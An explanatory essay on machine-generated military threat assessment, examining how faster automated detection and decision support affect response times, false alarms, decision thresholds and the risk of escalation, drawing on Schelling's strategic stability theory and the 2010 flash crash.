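# Machine-generated threat assessment: response times and the risk of escalation

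## From detection to response: the steps and the terms

Machine-generated threat assessment is the output of a military computer system that labels a detected object or event, rates how dangerous it is and, in some systems, proposes a response. Warships, air defence batteries and nuclear early-warning centres use some form of it. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists at least 89 countries that have automatic air defence systems.

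Armed forces value these systems largely for their speed. A missile can arrive within minutes, and a defender who takes too long to identify it cannot stop it. Critics reply that speed also leaves less time to notice a mistake, and that a mistaken shot at a tense moment can start or widen a war.

### One aircraft approaching one ship

When an unidentified aircraft flies towards a warship near a busy coast, there are seven steps from the first radar echo to any shot: detection, tracking, identification, threat assessment, recommendation, authorisation and action.

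Machines do nearly all the work in detection and tracking. In detection, the radar sends out radio pulses and registers a reflection. Tracking joins successive reflections, often from several sensors, into a single moving object with a position, course, speed and altitude. In their review of ground-based air defence, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) call this object a system track and warn that merging sensor data poorly at this level can produce poor proposals later in the chain.

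Identification labels an object as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. An "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system sends an aircraft a coded challenge, and the right answer marks it as friendly. An aircraft that does not answer may be an attacker or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Crews also load the flight paths of civil aircraft into the system. Some automated tests are very simple. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its present path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. These tests suit an incoming missile but are far too limited for a distant aircraft that may be an airliner.

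Threat assessment comes next, and it is harder to automate because it has to cover both capability and intent. Capability is what the aircraft could do to the ship, given its weapons, sensors and distance. Roux and van Vuuren consider this fairly straightforward to estimate. Intent must be inferred from indirect signs, such as heading, altitude, evasive manoeuvres or the switching on of a fire-control radar, and experienced officers can interpret the same signs differently.

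*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of how US Navy personnel make this judgement. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. They drew on 18 cues in all but typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air lane and its radar signature. Participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft and compared the data with how that type should behave. When the data conflicted with the guess, they kept the guess and found a way to reconcile the data with it.

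The researchers turned these habits into a rule-based algorithm that starts from a baseline rating and moves it up or down with each reading. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. When they ran it on contacts that 17 experienced participants had also rated, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71, within the range of variation among the participants. That is respectable agreement (about half the variance in common), but the comparison doesn't measure whether the ratings were correct. If officers tend to misjudge some kind of contact, an algorithm modelled on them may well make the same mistake more quickly.

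This step gives each track a score, and sorting the scores produces a ranked list. Close-in guns generally rank the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, estimates where a rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

A recommendation goes further and supplies a plan for which weapon to use against which target, and when. Military planners call this a course of action. Software can work down the ranked list and give each threat the best weapon available, or search for the best overall allocation, which is computationally hard when there are many weapons and targets. Some aids stop at the ranking. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, from Australia's defence science agency, DST Group, envisages a shipboard tool that ranks threats for the operator to consider alongside their own ranking.

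Somebody then has to authorise the shot, in one of two basic ways. With a human "in the loop", the operator must approve every launch. With a human "on the loop", the system can fire by itself once a commander has switched it on and the target falls within set limits, while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, only the on-the-loop system fires.

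The same equipment can operate manually or automatically. SIPRI's later report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, gives the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's integrated combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, so a human would decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft.

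The last step is action, which may be a missile launch, a burst of gunfire, electronic jamming, a radio warning or a change of course. The whole sequence can take only seconds. Rapier, which SIPRI described in 2017 as Britain's primary air defence system, took six seconds from detection to launch.

### What the machine leaves to the person

Information automation finds, highlights or sorts data and leaves the choice of action to a person. Decision automation recommends or selects an action. In the ship's case, the track and the label are information automation, and the weapon plan is decision automation. The ranked list is harder to place because it proposes no action but influences which contacts an operator looks at. A contact at the bottom may get no attention.

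Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place decision support on the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Support systems help people observe and orient by assembling a picture from raw data, and help them decide by generating and ranking courses of action. Wood and colleagues also want the debate to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often fails against another. Their argument has merit, since Phalanx's three tests have almost nothing in common with a language model that helps to plan an attack, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

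### Response time and time available

Response time is the interval from first detection to the action taken in reply. Time available is the interval from first detection to the last moment a reply can still work. Response time depends on the defender's equipment and procedures, while time available depends mostly on how far away the sensors detect the intruder, how fast it moves and the range of the defender's weapons.

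The time available and the response time need separate names because they can differ, as in this invented example. Suppose the radar picks up the aircraft 60 nautical miles away, closing at 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute, and a shot is useful only if the ship fires before the aircraft comes within 15 miles. The time available is six minutes. If the crew needs three minutes to assess the contact and two more to obtain approval and launch, the response time is five minutes.

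If the crew has a tool that cuts the assessment to thirty seconds, the captain gains two and a half minutes, though the total time available is still six minutes. The captain could use the gain to act sooner, firing at two and a half minutes, when the aircraft is some 41 miles off instead of about 22. Or the crew could spend the extra time checking, by calling the aircraft on civil frequencies, looking up airline schedules and watching whether it turns away. The ship would then still fire at minute five, if it fired at all, so the response time would be unchanged even though the assessment was much faster. The crew could also handle more cases by turning to the next contact on the screen.

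Automation often appeals mainly because it can handle more cases. The Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets at once. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021), a paper for the American research organisation MITRE, quotes Robert Cardillo, a former head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Cardillo estimated that eight million analysts would be needed to examine by hand the commercial images he expected over twenty years.

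A crew cannot use the same two and a half minutes for all three purposes, and an equipment specification does not show which one it will choose. SIPRI expects, in its later report, that relief from manual review will give people an opportunity for higher-order thinking. Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that faster threat detection requires commanders to act faster than experience or traditional procedure allows. Neither source gives a measurement to support its claim about behaviour. The time saved is also limited, because a faster assessment does not shorten the steps around it.

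### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to report a real one. The US Navy had a miss in 1987, when the crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi jet as a threat before its missiles hit the ship. It had a false alarm in July 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for an attacking warplane and shot it down. According to SIPRI, the Aegis system on the Vincennes had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and emitting on a civilian frequency. The false alarm came from the people reading the data, so a count of the machine's errors would not include it.

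Making a system more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. The severity of this trade-off depends on the base rate, how often a real attack occurs among the situations the system watches. Suppose one contact in 10,000 is an attacker, and a system flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Out of 10,000 contacts, it will flag about 101, of which only about one will be an attacker. Liebhaber and Feher list base rates among the additions to naval displays that came out of earlier interviews with air defence officers. An officer who sees only the word "hostile" cannot adjust for the base rate, and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, against other evidence.

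### How a conflict escalates

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a report by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. Each side judges for itself where that line is, and they may disagree.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly crosses such a line, expecting to be better off. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China entered the war. Accidental escalation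 starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies, which can conflict. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they do not stop a government from crossing a line it has not noticed or a bomb from falling in the wrong place. RAND warns that measures to deter deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely. Shooting down a misidentified airliner would count as an accident. If the ship's crew correctly identified a military patrol aircraft and fired in what they regarded as self-defence, but the other government saw an opening attack, the escalation would be inadvertent.

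*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare in history. This is compatible with RAND's examples, since Beijing authorised its entry into Korea and London authorised the raid on Berlin. Someone usually has to decide to act on an error or a misread signal before it becomes a larger war, so it matters how long that person has to decide and what the screen shows them.

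### The claim for speed

Supporters of faster assessment argue that forces need it to compete with their adversaries. Convery argues that intelligence services must see, understand and share information faster so that commanders can act faster, or their forces will lose the initiative and potentially the fight. His main example is Project Convergence 2020, a US Army test in which, by the Army's account, automation cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A human still approved the shot, and Convery notes that this was one engagement in a test environment.

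Roux and van Vuuren explain the doctrine behind the claim. The side that goes round the OODA loop faster gains a little with each cycle, until the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists. Speed matters relative to the enemy, so even a small lead can be decisive if a force exploits it repeatedly. They add that a commander must still be willing to wait when the situation calls for it. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) sees advantage shifting to forces that can act coherently "at computational speed". Yet she would keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a state to a course, partly to control escalation.

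The claim combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether faster assessment shortens the whole response, from first detection to action. Trials and field records can answer this if they include the time taken by every step, not only the one the machine took over. The second is whether a shorter response makes escalation more or less likely. A quick and correct interception may end a raid before it causes losses that would lead to retaliation, but a quick mistake may kill people on the other side and give their government a reason to retaliate. The answer also depends on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, and timing one ship's responses cannot measure that.

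## When saved time helps a single defender: the arithmetic

### Steps in series

Faster assessment can shorten a response by at most the time assessment originally took. A hypothetical air defence unit needs 60 seconds for detection, 240 for assessment, 300 for authorisation and 120 for action. Each step starts only when the previous one ends, so the response takes 720 seconds. Software that assesses ten times faster cuts the 240 seconds to 24 and the total to 504, a saving of 30 per cent. Even instant assessment would leave 480 seconds, so faster assessment can save at most a third of the response time.

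Saving 216 seconds changes whether the unit can reply in time only if it has between 504 and 720 seconds. If it has 15 minutes, it can reply in time without the software, though the software gives it longer to check. Seven minutes is too short even with the software.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) simulated a longer chain of 17 decisions against three attacks that left 58.65, 9.72 and 1.51 minutes to respond. They had no measured decision times, so they set the time per decision at one-seventeenth of the longest period for unaided people (about 3.45 minutes) and one-seventeenth of the shortest for full automation (about 0.09 minutes). Unaided people defeated the slowest threat every time, but setting their decision time this way almost guaranteed that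 result.

The team rated how risky it would be to automate each decision and gave people a larger role in the riskier ones. This arrangement failed against the 9.72-minute attack in all 1,000 simulated runs, because the missile arrived while the defenders were still choosing how to attack it. When the team raised the level of automation for six decisions, the defence succeeded in all 1,000. The team had rated five of those six as a moderate or high risk to automate, including the check on how close friendly forces were. Once software had taken over the safe steps, most of the remaining delay was in the steps the team least wanted to automate.

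Full automation of all 17 decisions succeeded against the 1.51-minute attack in 835 of 1,000 runs. Success means only that the defence finished in time, because the simulation assumes a single missile, perfect detection and an interceptor that never misses.

When many objects are in the air, alerts can queue for the officer who authorises shots. Suppose the officer needs five minutes per alert on average, and so can clear 12 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary, the standard formula for the average wait is λ / (μ(μ − λ)), where λ is the number of alerts arriving per hour and μ the number the officer can clear. Six alerts an hour give an average wait of five minutes, and ten give 25 minutes. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. If the new software saves 3.6 minutes on each assessment but sends the officer ten alerts an hour instead of six, the average response becomes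 about 16 minutes slower. A ranked list would let the officer take the most urgent alert first, if the ranking is right, but the other alerts would wait longer.

### How much an alarm proves

Where attacks are rare, most of the alerts in that queue are false. For the earlier example of one attacker among 10,000 contacts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

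This calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. The system flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless objects, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 99, to 1 to 101. An alarm from a second sensor of the same quality multiplies them by 99 again if the two sensors' errors are independent. The table gives the results for these invented sensors, with a second column for a prior probability (the estimate before any alarm) of 1 in 100.

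| Independent sensors raising an alarm | Probability of attack, prior 1 in 10,000 | Probability of attack, prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 99% |
| Three | 99% | 99.99% |

The second column could describe a crisis, when one alarm makes an attack seem as likely as two would in quiet times, although the sensors are no better. Nobody can calculate the prior for a nuclear attack by counting past cases, so *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief. A government that overestimates the danger before an alarm will also overestimate the probability of attack after one.

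The figures in the table depend on the two sensors' errors being independent. If whatever fools the first sensor always fools the second, the probability stays at 1 per cent after a second alarm. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms, two agreeing alarms give a probability of about 9 per cent instead of 50. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats dependent sources as a single source in its model of intelligence warnings. Running the same radar data through a second program, or asking an officer who sees only the program's label, would not count as a second sensor.

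The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate when the base rate is low. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) assumed a computer network that records a million events a day, of which 20 belong to break-ins. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every break-in is right in about two-thirds of its alarms. If it catches only 70 per cent, it is still right in 58 per cent of them. But a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers the figure to about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected faster computers to make the problem worse, because they would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. He also believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Military sensors have different rates, but a force that scans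 more objects without facing more attackers has the same problem.

### When to act on an alarm

An improbable alarm can still justify action if the action is cheap and a miss would be disastrous. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L_false the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from failing to act against a real attack. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and not acting has one of p × L_miss. Acting is therefore better when

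p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

Suppose a wasted interceptor counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missile that gets through as a loss of 1,000. The threshold for firing is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is real is well above it. This assumes that a mistaken shot hits nothing of value. If the object might be an airliner, and the defender counts its destruction as equal to the loss of the ship, both losses are 1,000 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

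A nuclear counterstrike has a much higher threshold. L_miss covers only the harm that acting would prevent, and a counterstrike does not stop warheads already in flight. It mainly saves the defender's own missiles, which the attack might destroy on the ground. Suppose a government considers a counterstrike on a false alarm 100 times worse than holding back during a real attack. It should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above 100/101, or 99.01 per cent. One alarm, at 1 per cent, is far below that threshold, and even three agreeing sensors, at 98.98 per cent, fall just short.

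Governments could dispute the ratio of 100 to 1. A government that believed a first strike would destroy its whole ability to retaliate, and that this vulnerability invited an attack, might consider the two errors equally bad. The threshold would then be 50 per cent, which two agreeing sensors almost reach. Forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, raise the threshold because they reduce what a government loses by waiting.

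Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, studied this choice for US nuclear forces. They compared four policies, from launching only after impact to launching on warning, and proposed a way to calculate each policy's probability of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond to a real one. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* adds that such a rule can minimise risk only if the detection system indicates an upper limit to the impending deaths. Without that limit, L_miss in the formula can grow without bound, which pushes the threshold towards zero, so that any alarm would justify a launch.

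### When waiting is worth its cost

So far the defender has had to choose using the evidence it already has, but it may also be able to wait for more. Waiting is worthwhile when the next piece of evidence would reduce the expected loss by more than the delay would increase it.

In the interceptor example, the alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, a wasted interceptor is a loss of 1, and a missed attacker is a loss of 1,000. Firing at once therefore has an expected loss of 0.99. If the crew waits for a second independent sensor and fires only if it also raises an alarm, the expected loss from wasted interceptors falls to 0.01. The second sensor will occasionally miss a real attacker, which adds about 0.10. The total is 0.11, which is 0.88 less than for firing at once, provided the later shot works as well as the earlier one would have.

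If the delay makes a late shot useless, waiting adds an expected loss of 9.7, about 11 times the saving from waiting. The crew should therefore wait if the delay would spoil fewer than about one in 11 of the shots that would have stopped a real attacker, and otherwise fire. If a faster assessment delivers the second reading in time when it used to arrive too late, the crew can avoid most of the wasted shots without giving up a useful one.

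The evidence often arrives as a stream of readings, and the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for that case. The defender multiplies the odds by the weight of each new reading and decides once the result crosses an upper or a lower threshold. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2015 paper on Wald's test, notes that the test gives the shortest average decision time for a given probability of error when the readings are independent and of the same kind. A defender using it decides clear cases early and takes longer over doubtful ones, whereas a fixed deadline allows the same time for both.

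The threshold can change over time. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) calculates the best threshold for a decision-maker who can collect data over five periods. The required strength of evidence falls as fewer periods remain and as further data become more expensive. A crew that asks for less proof as a missile approaches may therefore be following a sensible rule, even though it will make more mistakes near the deadline.

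Some threats also disappear while the defender waits. Jones describes this for car collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more often unnecessary, partly because the hazard may pass by itself. Similarly, an aircraft approaching a ship may turn away while the crew waits. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

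Blum and Paté-Cornell applied this reasoning to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In their model, a US Navy analyst decides every 12 hours whether to warn of an attack or wait. The analyst's only new signal is radio silence from the Japanese carriers. They gave silence a probability of 0.8 if the carriers were on the open ocean and 0.2 if they were near the Japanese-held islands where radio traffic was usually heavy, so silence counts as evidence that the carriers were on the open ocean.

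Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the defenders of Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, needed two days' notice, and that a successful surprise attack would cause 100,000 times the loss of an alert. An alert was therefore worthwhile even at a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The model issued one on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within two days was too small to show on their graph. In the model, there was no benefit in warning earlier than the required notice. Blum and Paté-Cornell say that there is only the slightest evidence that US commanders held the assumed values, and that the date of the alert depends heavily on the assumed losses. Their exercise shows how to time a warning, but it can't establish that the method would have saved the fleet.

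### More cases, more errors

If a force uses the saved time to handle more cases, it can become more accurate and still make more mistakes. In an invented example, analysts make 1,000 assessments a month and get 2 per cent wrong, which is 20 errors. Software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but lets them make 10,000 assessments a month, which results in 100 errors.

The additional errors may still be worth accepting. The analysts now make 8,920 more correct assessments and 80 more wrong ones, which is a net benefit if the harm from one error is less than the benefit of about 111 correct assessments. This assumes that the extra cases matter as much as the original 1,000, which is doubtful if the analysts used to assess the most important cases first.

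The number of errors can matter more for escalation than the error rate. Suppose each error has a 1 per cent chance of provoking retaliation, independently of the others. Twenty errors give an 18 per cent chance of at least one retaliation, and 100 errors give a 63 per cent chance.

*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) calls for AI-driven targeting that scales to hundreds of strikes a day. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, works for Oracle, which sells cloud computing, so he has a commercial interest in this recommendation. At 500 strikes a day, a 1 per cent error rate would mean five wrong strikes daily. A report on Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sensors and weapons, advises against setting goals based on the number of targets in a given time. According to UK Defence Journal, the report says such goals can make a force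 more lethal but warns that they could squeeze out human judgement.

### The conditions for speed to help

Speed is most likely to help a single defender when the time available is short, the automated step used to be slow, independent checks support the alarm, and the action is limited or reversible. Each of these conditions has exceptions.

The time available can be too short for faster assessment to help. Jones and colleagues left two US Army radars, with ranges of 10 and 20 kilometres, out of their simulation because they gave defenders well under a minute to respond. A defender who relies on such a radar needs a longer detection range, which better software won't provide.

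A fast tool is also of little use when another step causes the delay. Air & Space Forces Association's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) quotes Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force, who pointed out that no data link can produce a nine-minute response if the aircraft is 20 minutes from its target. The Air Force avoided this delay by arming its Predator surveillance drones, which were often already overhead. In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, where more than a dozen countries voted on possible targets, approval took an average of 14 days per target. Automating a step can still help when another step is slower. In the invented unit with the 720-second response, authorisation takes longest, but a faster assessment saves 30 per cent.

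Independent checks are less necessary when the base rate is high and acting on a false alarm does little harm. Suppose a ship is under missile attack and one in ten of the objects its last-defence gun evaluates is a real missile. With the same 99 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, a single alarm is right about 92 per cent of the time. Waiting for a second sensor could mean losing the ship, while a needless burst over empty sea wastes only ammunition. If an airliner is nearby, a mistake could do far more harm, and the crew has a good reason to switch the gun to manual.

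Firing an interceptor is a limited action, but it can't be reversed once the interceptor has hit an airliner. Sending a fleet to sea is easy to reverse, and in the Pearl Harbor model it has almost no downside. But only one side makes decisions in that model, whereas a real opponent may see the ships leave and conclude that an attack is coming.

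## Why speed on both sides can cause escalation: theory and its critics

The calculation changes when an opponent watches a defender's precautions and reacts to them, because a step that makes one side safer can frighten the other. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the standard account of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He starts with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

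### When fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack

Schelling turned the burglar problem into a game between two countries, each of which can attack or hold back. The table gives his illustrative values for the outcomes, with country A's value first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each country and even a successful surprise attack is worth only 0.5, so neither wants a war. A should hold back if it is sure that B will, but it should attack if it is sure that B will attack, because attacking is then worth 0 and holding back is worth −0.5.

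Usually A will be unsure. Let p be the probability that B attacks, h the value of a successful surprise attack, and −h the value to its victim. Holding back is then worth (1 − p) − ph on average, and attacking is worth (1 − p)h. A does better by holding back as long as

p < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, A should hold back unless it puts the chance that B will attack above 50 per cent. Weapons that strike faster or more accurately can raise h. If h rises to 0.9, A should attack once it puts that chance above 10 per cent, even though it still prefers peace. B can make the same calculation. If B knows that A's estimate is above the threshold, B should attack too, even if it has no other reason to.

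Schelling found that this reasoning did not produce the gradual spiral he had expected, in which each round of "he thinks that I think" made war a little more likely. If both countries calculate correctly, and each knows that the other's chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally is below the limit, neither has any further reason for fear. If that chance is above the limit, both attack at once. To get a gradual spiral, Schelling had to add either an unreliable warning system or nervousness, which makes a frightened person more likely to shoot without deciding to.

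### Alarm thresholds that chase each other

A government that grows more afraid of an attack will retaliate on weaker evidence from its warning system, which is sensible for a single defender. But this makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives the other government a reason to retaliate on weaker evidence too.

In Schelling's model, the process settles down only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1. If each side responds to a one-point rise in the other's chance of a mistaken attack by accepting a half-point rise in its own, an initial one-point rise on side A grows to 1.33 points and stops. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point, the rise grows to about 5.3 points. With stronger reactions, the increases can continue until war breaks out.

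Better warning can also make war less likely, because an attacker gains from surprise only if the victim's warning fails. If h is 0.9 and both countries' systems detect 80 per cent of attacks, the gain from attacking falls to 0.18 and the limit on p rises from 10 to 82 per cent. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's warning system. He added that some improvements backfire, because they lead each government to choose a setting that produces more false alarms.

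In Schelling's model, the effect of speed therefore depends on what becomes faster. Faster strikes increase the advantage of attacking first, while faster and more reliable warning can reduce it. Software that combines sensor data may do both, since the same data can help a force detect an incoming attack and find targets for its own.

Schelling applied the idea to history in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted in the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026). In 1914, railways could carry an army to the border within days, and the army that arrived first had an advantage. The timetables were very hard to pause. Russia could mobilise fully and alarm Germany, or mobilise only against Austria and leave itself exposed, because it could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one. Schelling thought the same technology would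 have favoured the defender if a hundred miles of rough sea had separated the countries. Quick mobilisation was dangerous because it favoured the attacker and was hard to stop.

He saw a similar danger in nuclear missiles that must launch within fifteen minutes of a warning, possibly a false one, or risk destruction on the ground. Submarines and protected silos reduce this pressure, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty launch. Both sides can then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

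Some critics question whether stability in this sense is always desirable or even consistent. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in a roundtable on Schelling, finds tensions and contradictions in the concept, despite its influence on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Schelling conceded that some instability may encourage caution, as passengers sit more carefully in a canoe than in a rowing boat. If governments believed that small wars could never grow, they might start more of them. But instability encourages caution only if leaders know about the danger and have time to act on it, so a risk hidden in the interaction of two programs would not make anyone more careful.

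### Machines that react to machines

More recent writers have applied the argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue that these weapons will spread easily and fuel an arms race, making crises less stable and escalation more likely. They base this forecast on analogies with the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled aircraft. In a chapter on nuclear stability in a SIPRI volume (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz considers conventional uses of AI as well as its use in nuclear command and delivery systems. The speed of conventional war affects nuclear stability because a government that expects to lose its army in hours has less time to find an alternative to nuclear weapons.

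These fears can be dangerous even if they are inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on escalation will probably depend as much on what states believe it can do as on what it does. In Schelling's game, an exaggerated view of an opponent's software could raise h, the advantage that a government expects from striking first.

Two automated systems could also start fighting without either government deciding to strike first. For example, two hostile patrol ships might be a few miles apart, each with software that can respond without the crew's approval. Ship A's software misidentifies a flock of birds as a drone and switches on its fire-control radar. Ship B's software classifies the radar signal as preparation to fire and launches two armed drones. Ship A's software now detects a real threat and fires. Only the first identification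 was wrong, and each commander might have approved all the rules in advance.

A confrontation escalates if each response is stronger than the last, and faster systems make more responses before a person can intervene. Suppose the systems on two opposing ships each respond 20 per cent more strongly than the other just did, and the officers need five minutes to understand the situation and stop it. At one response a minute, there are five responses and the confrontation becomes about 2.5 times as intense. At one a second, there are 300, and the ships would run out of weapons long before the officers could act. If each response were instead 20 per cent weaker than the last, the confrontation would fade, and faster systems would end it sooner.

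### The 2010 stock-market crash

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, calls such a runaway exchange a "flash war" in *Army of None*. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within half an hour.

US regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program based its selling rate on trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. The fall in futures ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

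War is more dangerous than a market in one respect, because no authority can halt both sides at once the way an exchange can halt trading. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades that day, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can buy and sell thousands of times a second, but drones and missiles need time to travel, and forces have a limited supply of them. Trading programs also don't need permission for each trade, while people still approve many lethal shots. A clash between patrol ships does not become a war between countries unless leaders respond to it, and they can take longer to respond than the ships did.

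The comparison therefore works best for actions that take effect almost instantly and that commanders have authorised in advance, such as some cyber operations, electronic jamming and missile defence. It is of little use for understanding an invasion or a nuclear launch that requires a president's order. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* treats competing algorithms as one danger among several, alongside false positives, deliberate deception and scattered command. He names the last of these after the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, after negotiators had signed a peace treaty but before the news had crossed the Atlantic.

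### Whether faster warning calms a crisis

Several writers think that faster assessment could make nuclear war less likely. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the British institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. She warns, however, that a false positive could do the opposite. Developers have few records of nuclear crises to train a system on, so it may misread a new one.

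Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, compares AI advice with what a president has now, which may be only minutes to choose from a limited menu of prepared plans after a nuclear warning. According to Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, a well-designed tool could draw up an alternative that spares certain targets and estimate how many civilians that plan would kill. The president might still decide worse than with hours of expert advice, but those hours won't be available. Ford's comparison is the right one for judging such a tool, though it assumes that the tool's estimates are sound. A president who can tailor a strike in minutes may also find it easier to order one.

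SIPRI and the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore put more weight on the loss of time. In a 2025 paper on nuclear escalation, SIPRI warns that the pace of AI-driven warfare could leave leaders less time to decide and make misperception and overreaction more likely. This is compatible with Messmer's argument. Faster assessment leaves more of the available time for thought, but that time shrinks if the opponent's forces also move and strike faster. The net effect depends on which change is larger, and neither institute measures it.

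Leaders may not use the extra time to think, either. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (RSIS, 2026) points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to conclude what an opponent intends. AI can flag unusual ship movements in seconds, but it can't settle whether they are a political signal or preparation for war. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, both readings were plausible. A government may respond to an AI warning by raising readiness, sending surveillance aircraft or consulting allies. Each step is reasonable, but the opponent may see the aircraft as a search for targets. RSIS cites the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 as cases in which time to reassess mattered.

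This is Schelling's spiral, except that each side takes precautions instead of attacking. It can happen even when the warning system makes no errors, because a correct report of ship movements can still lead to a deployment that frightens the other side.

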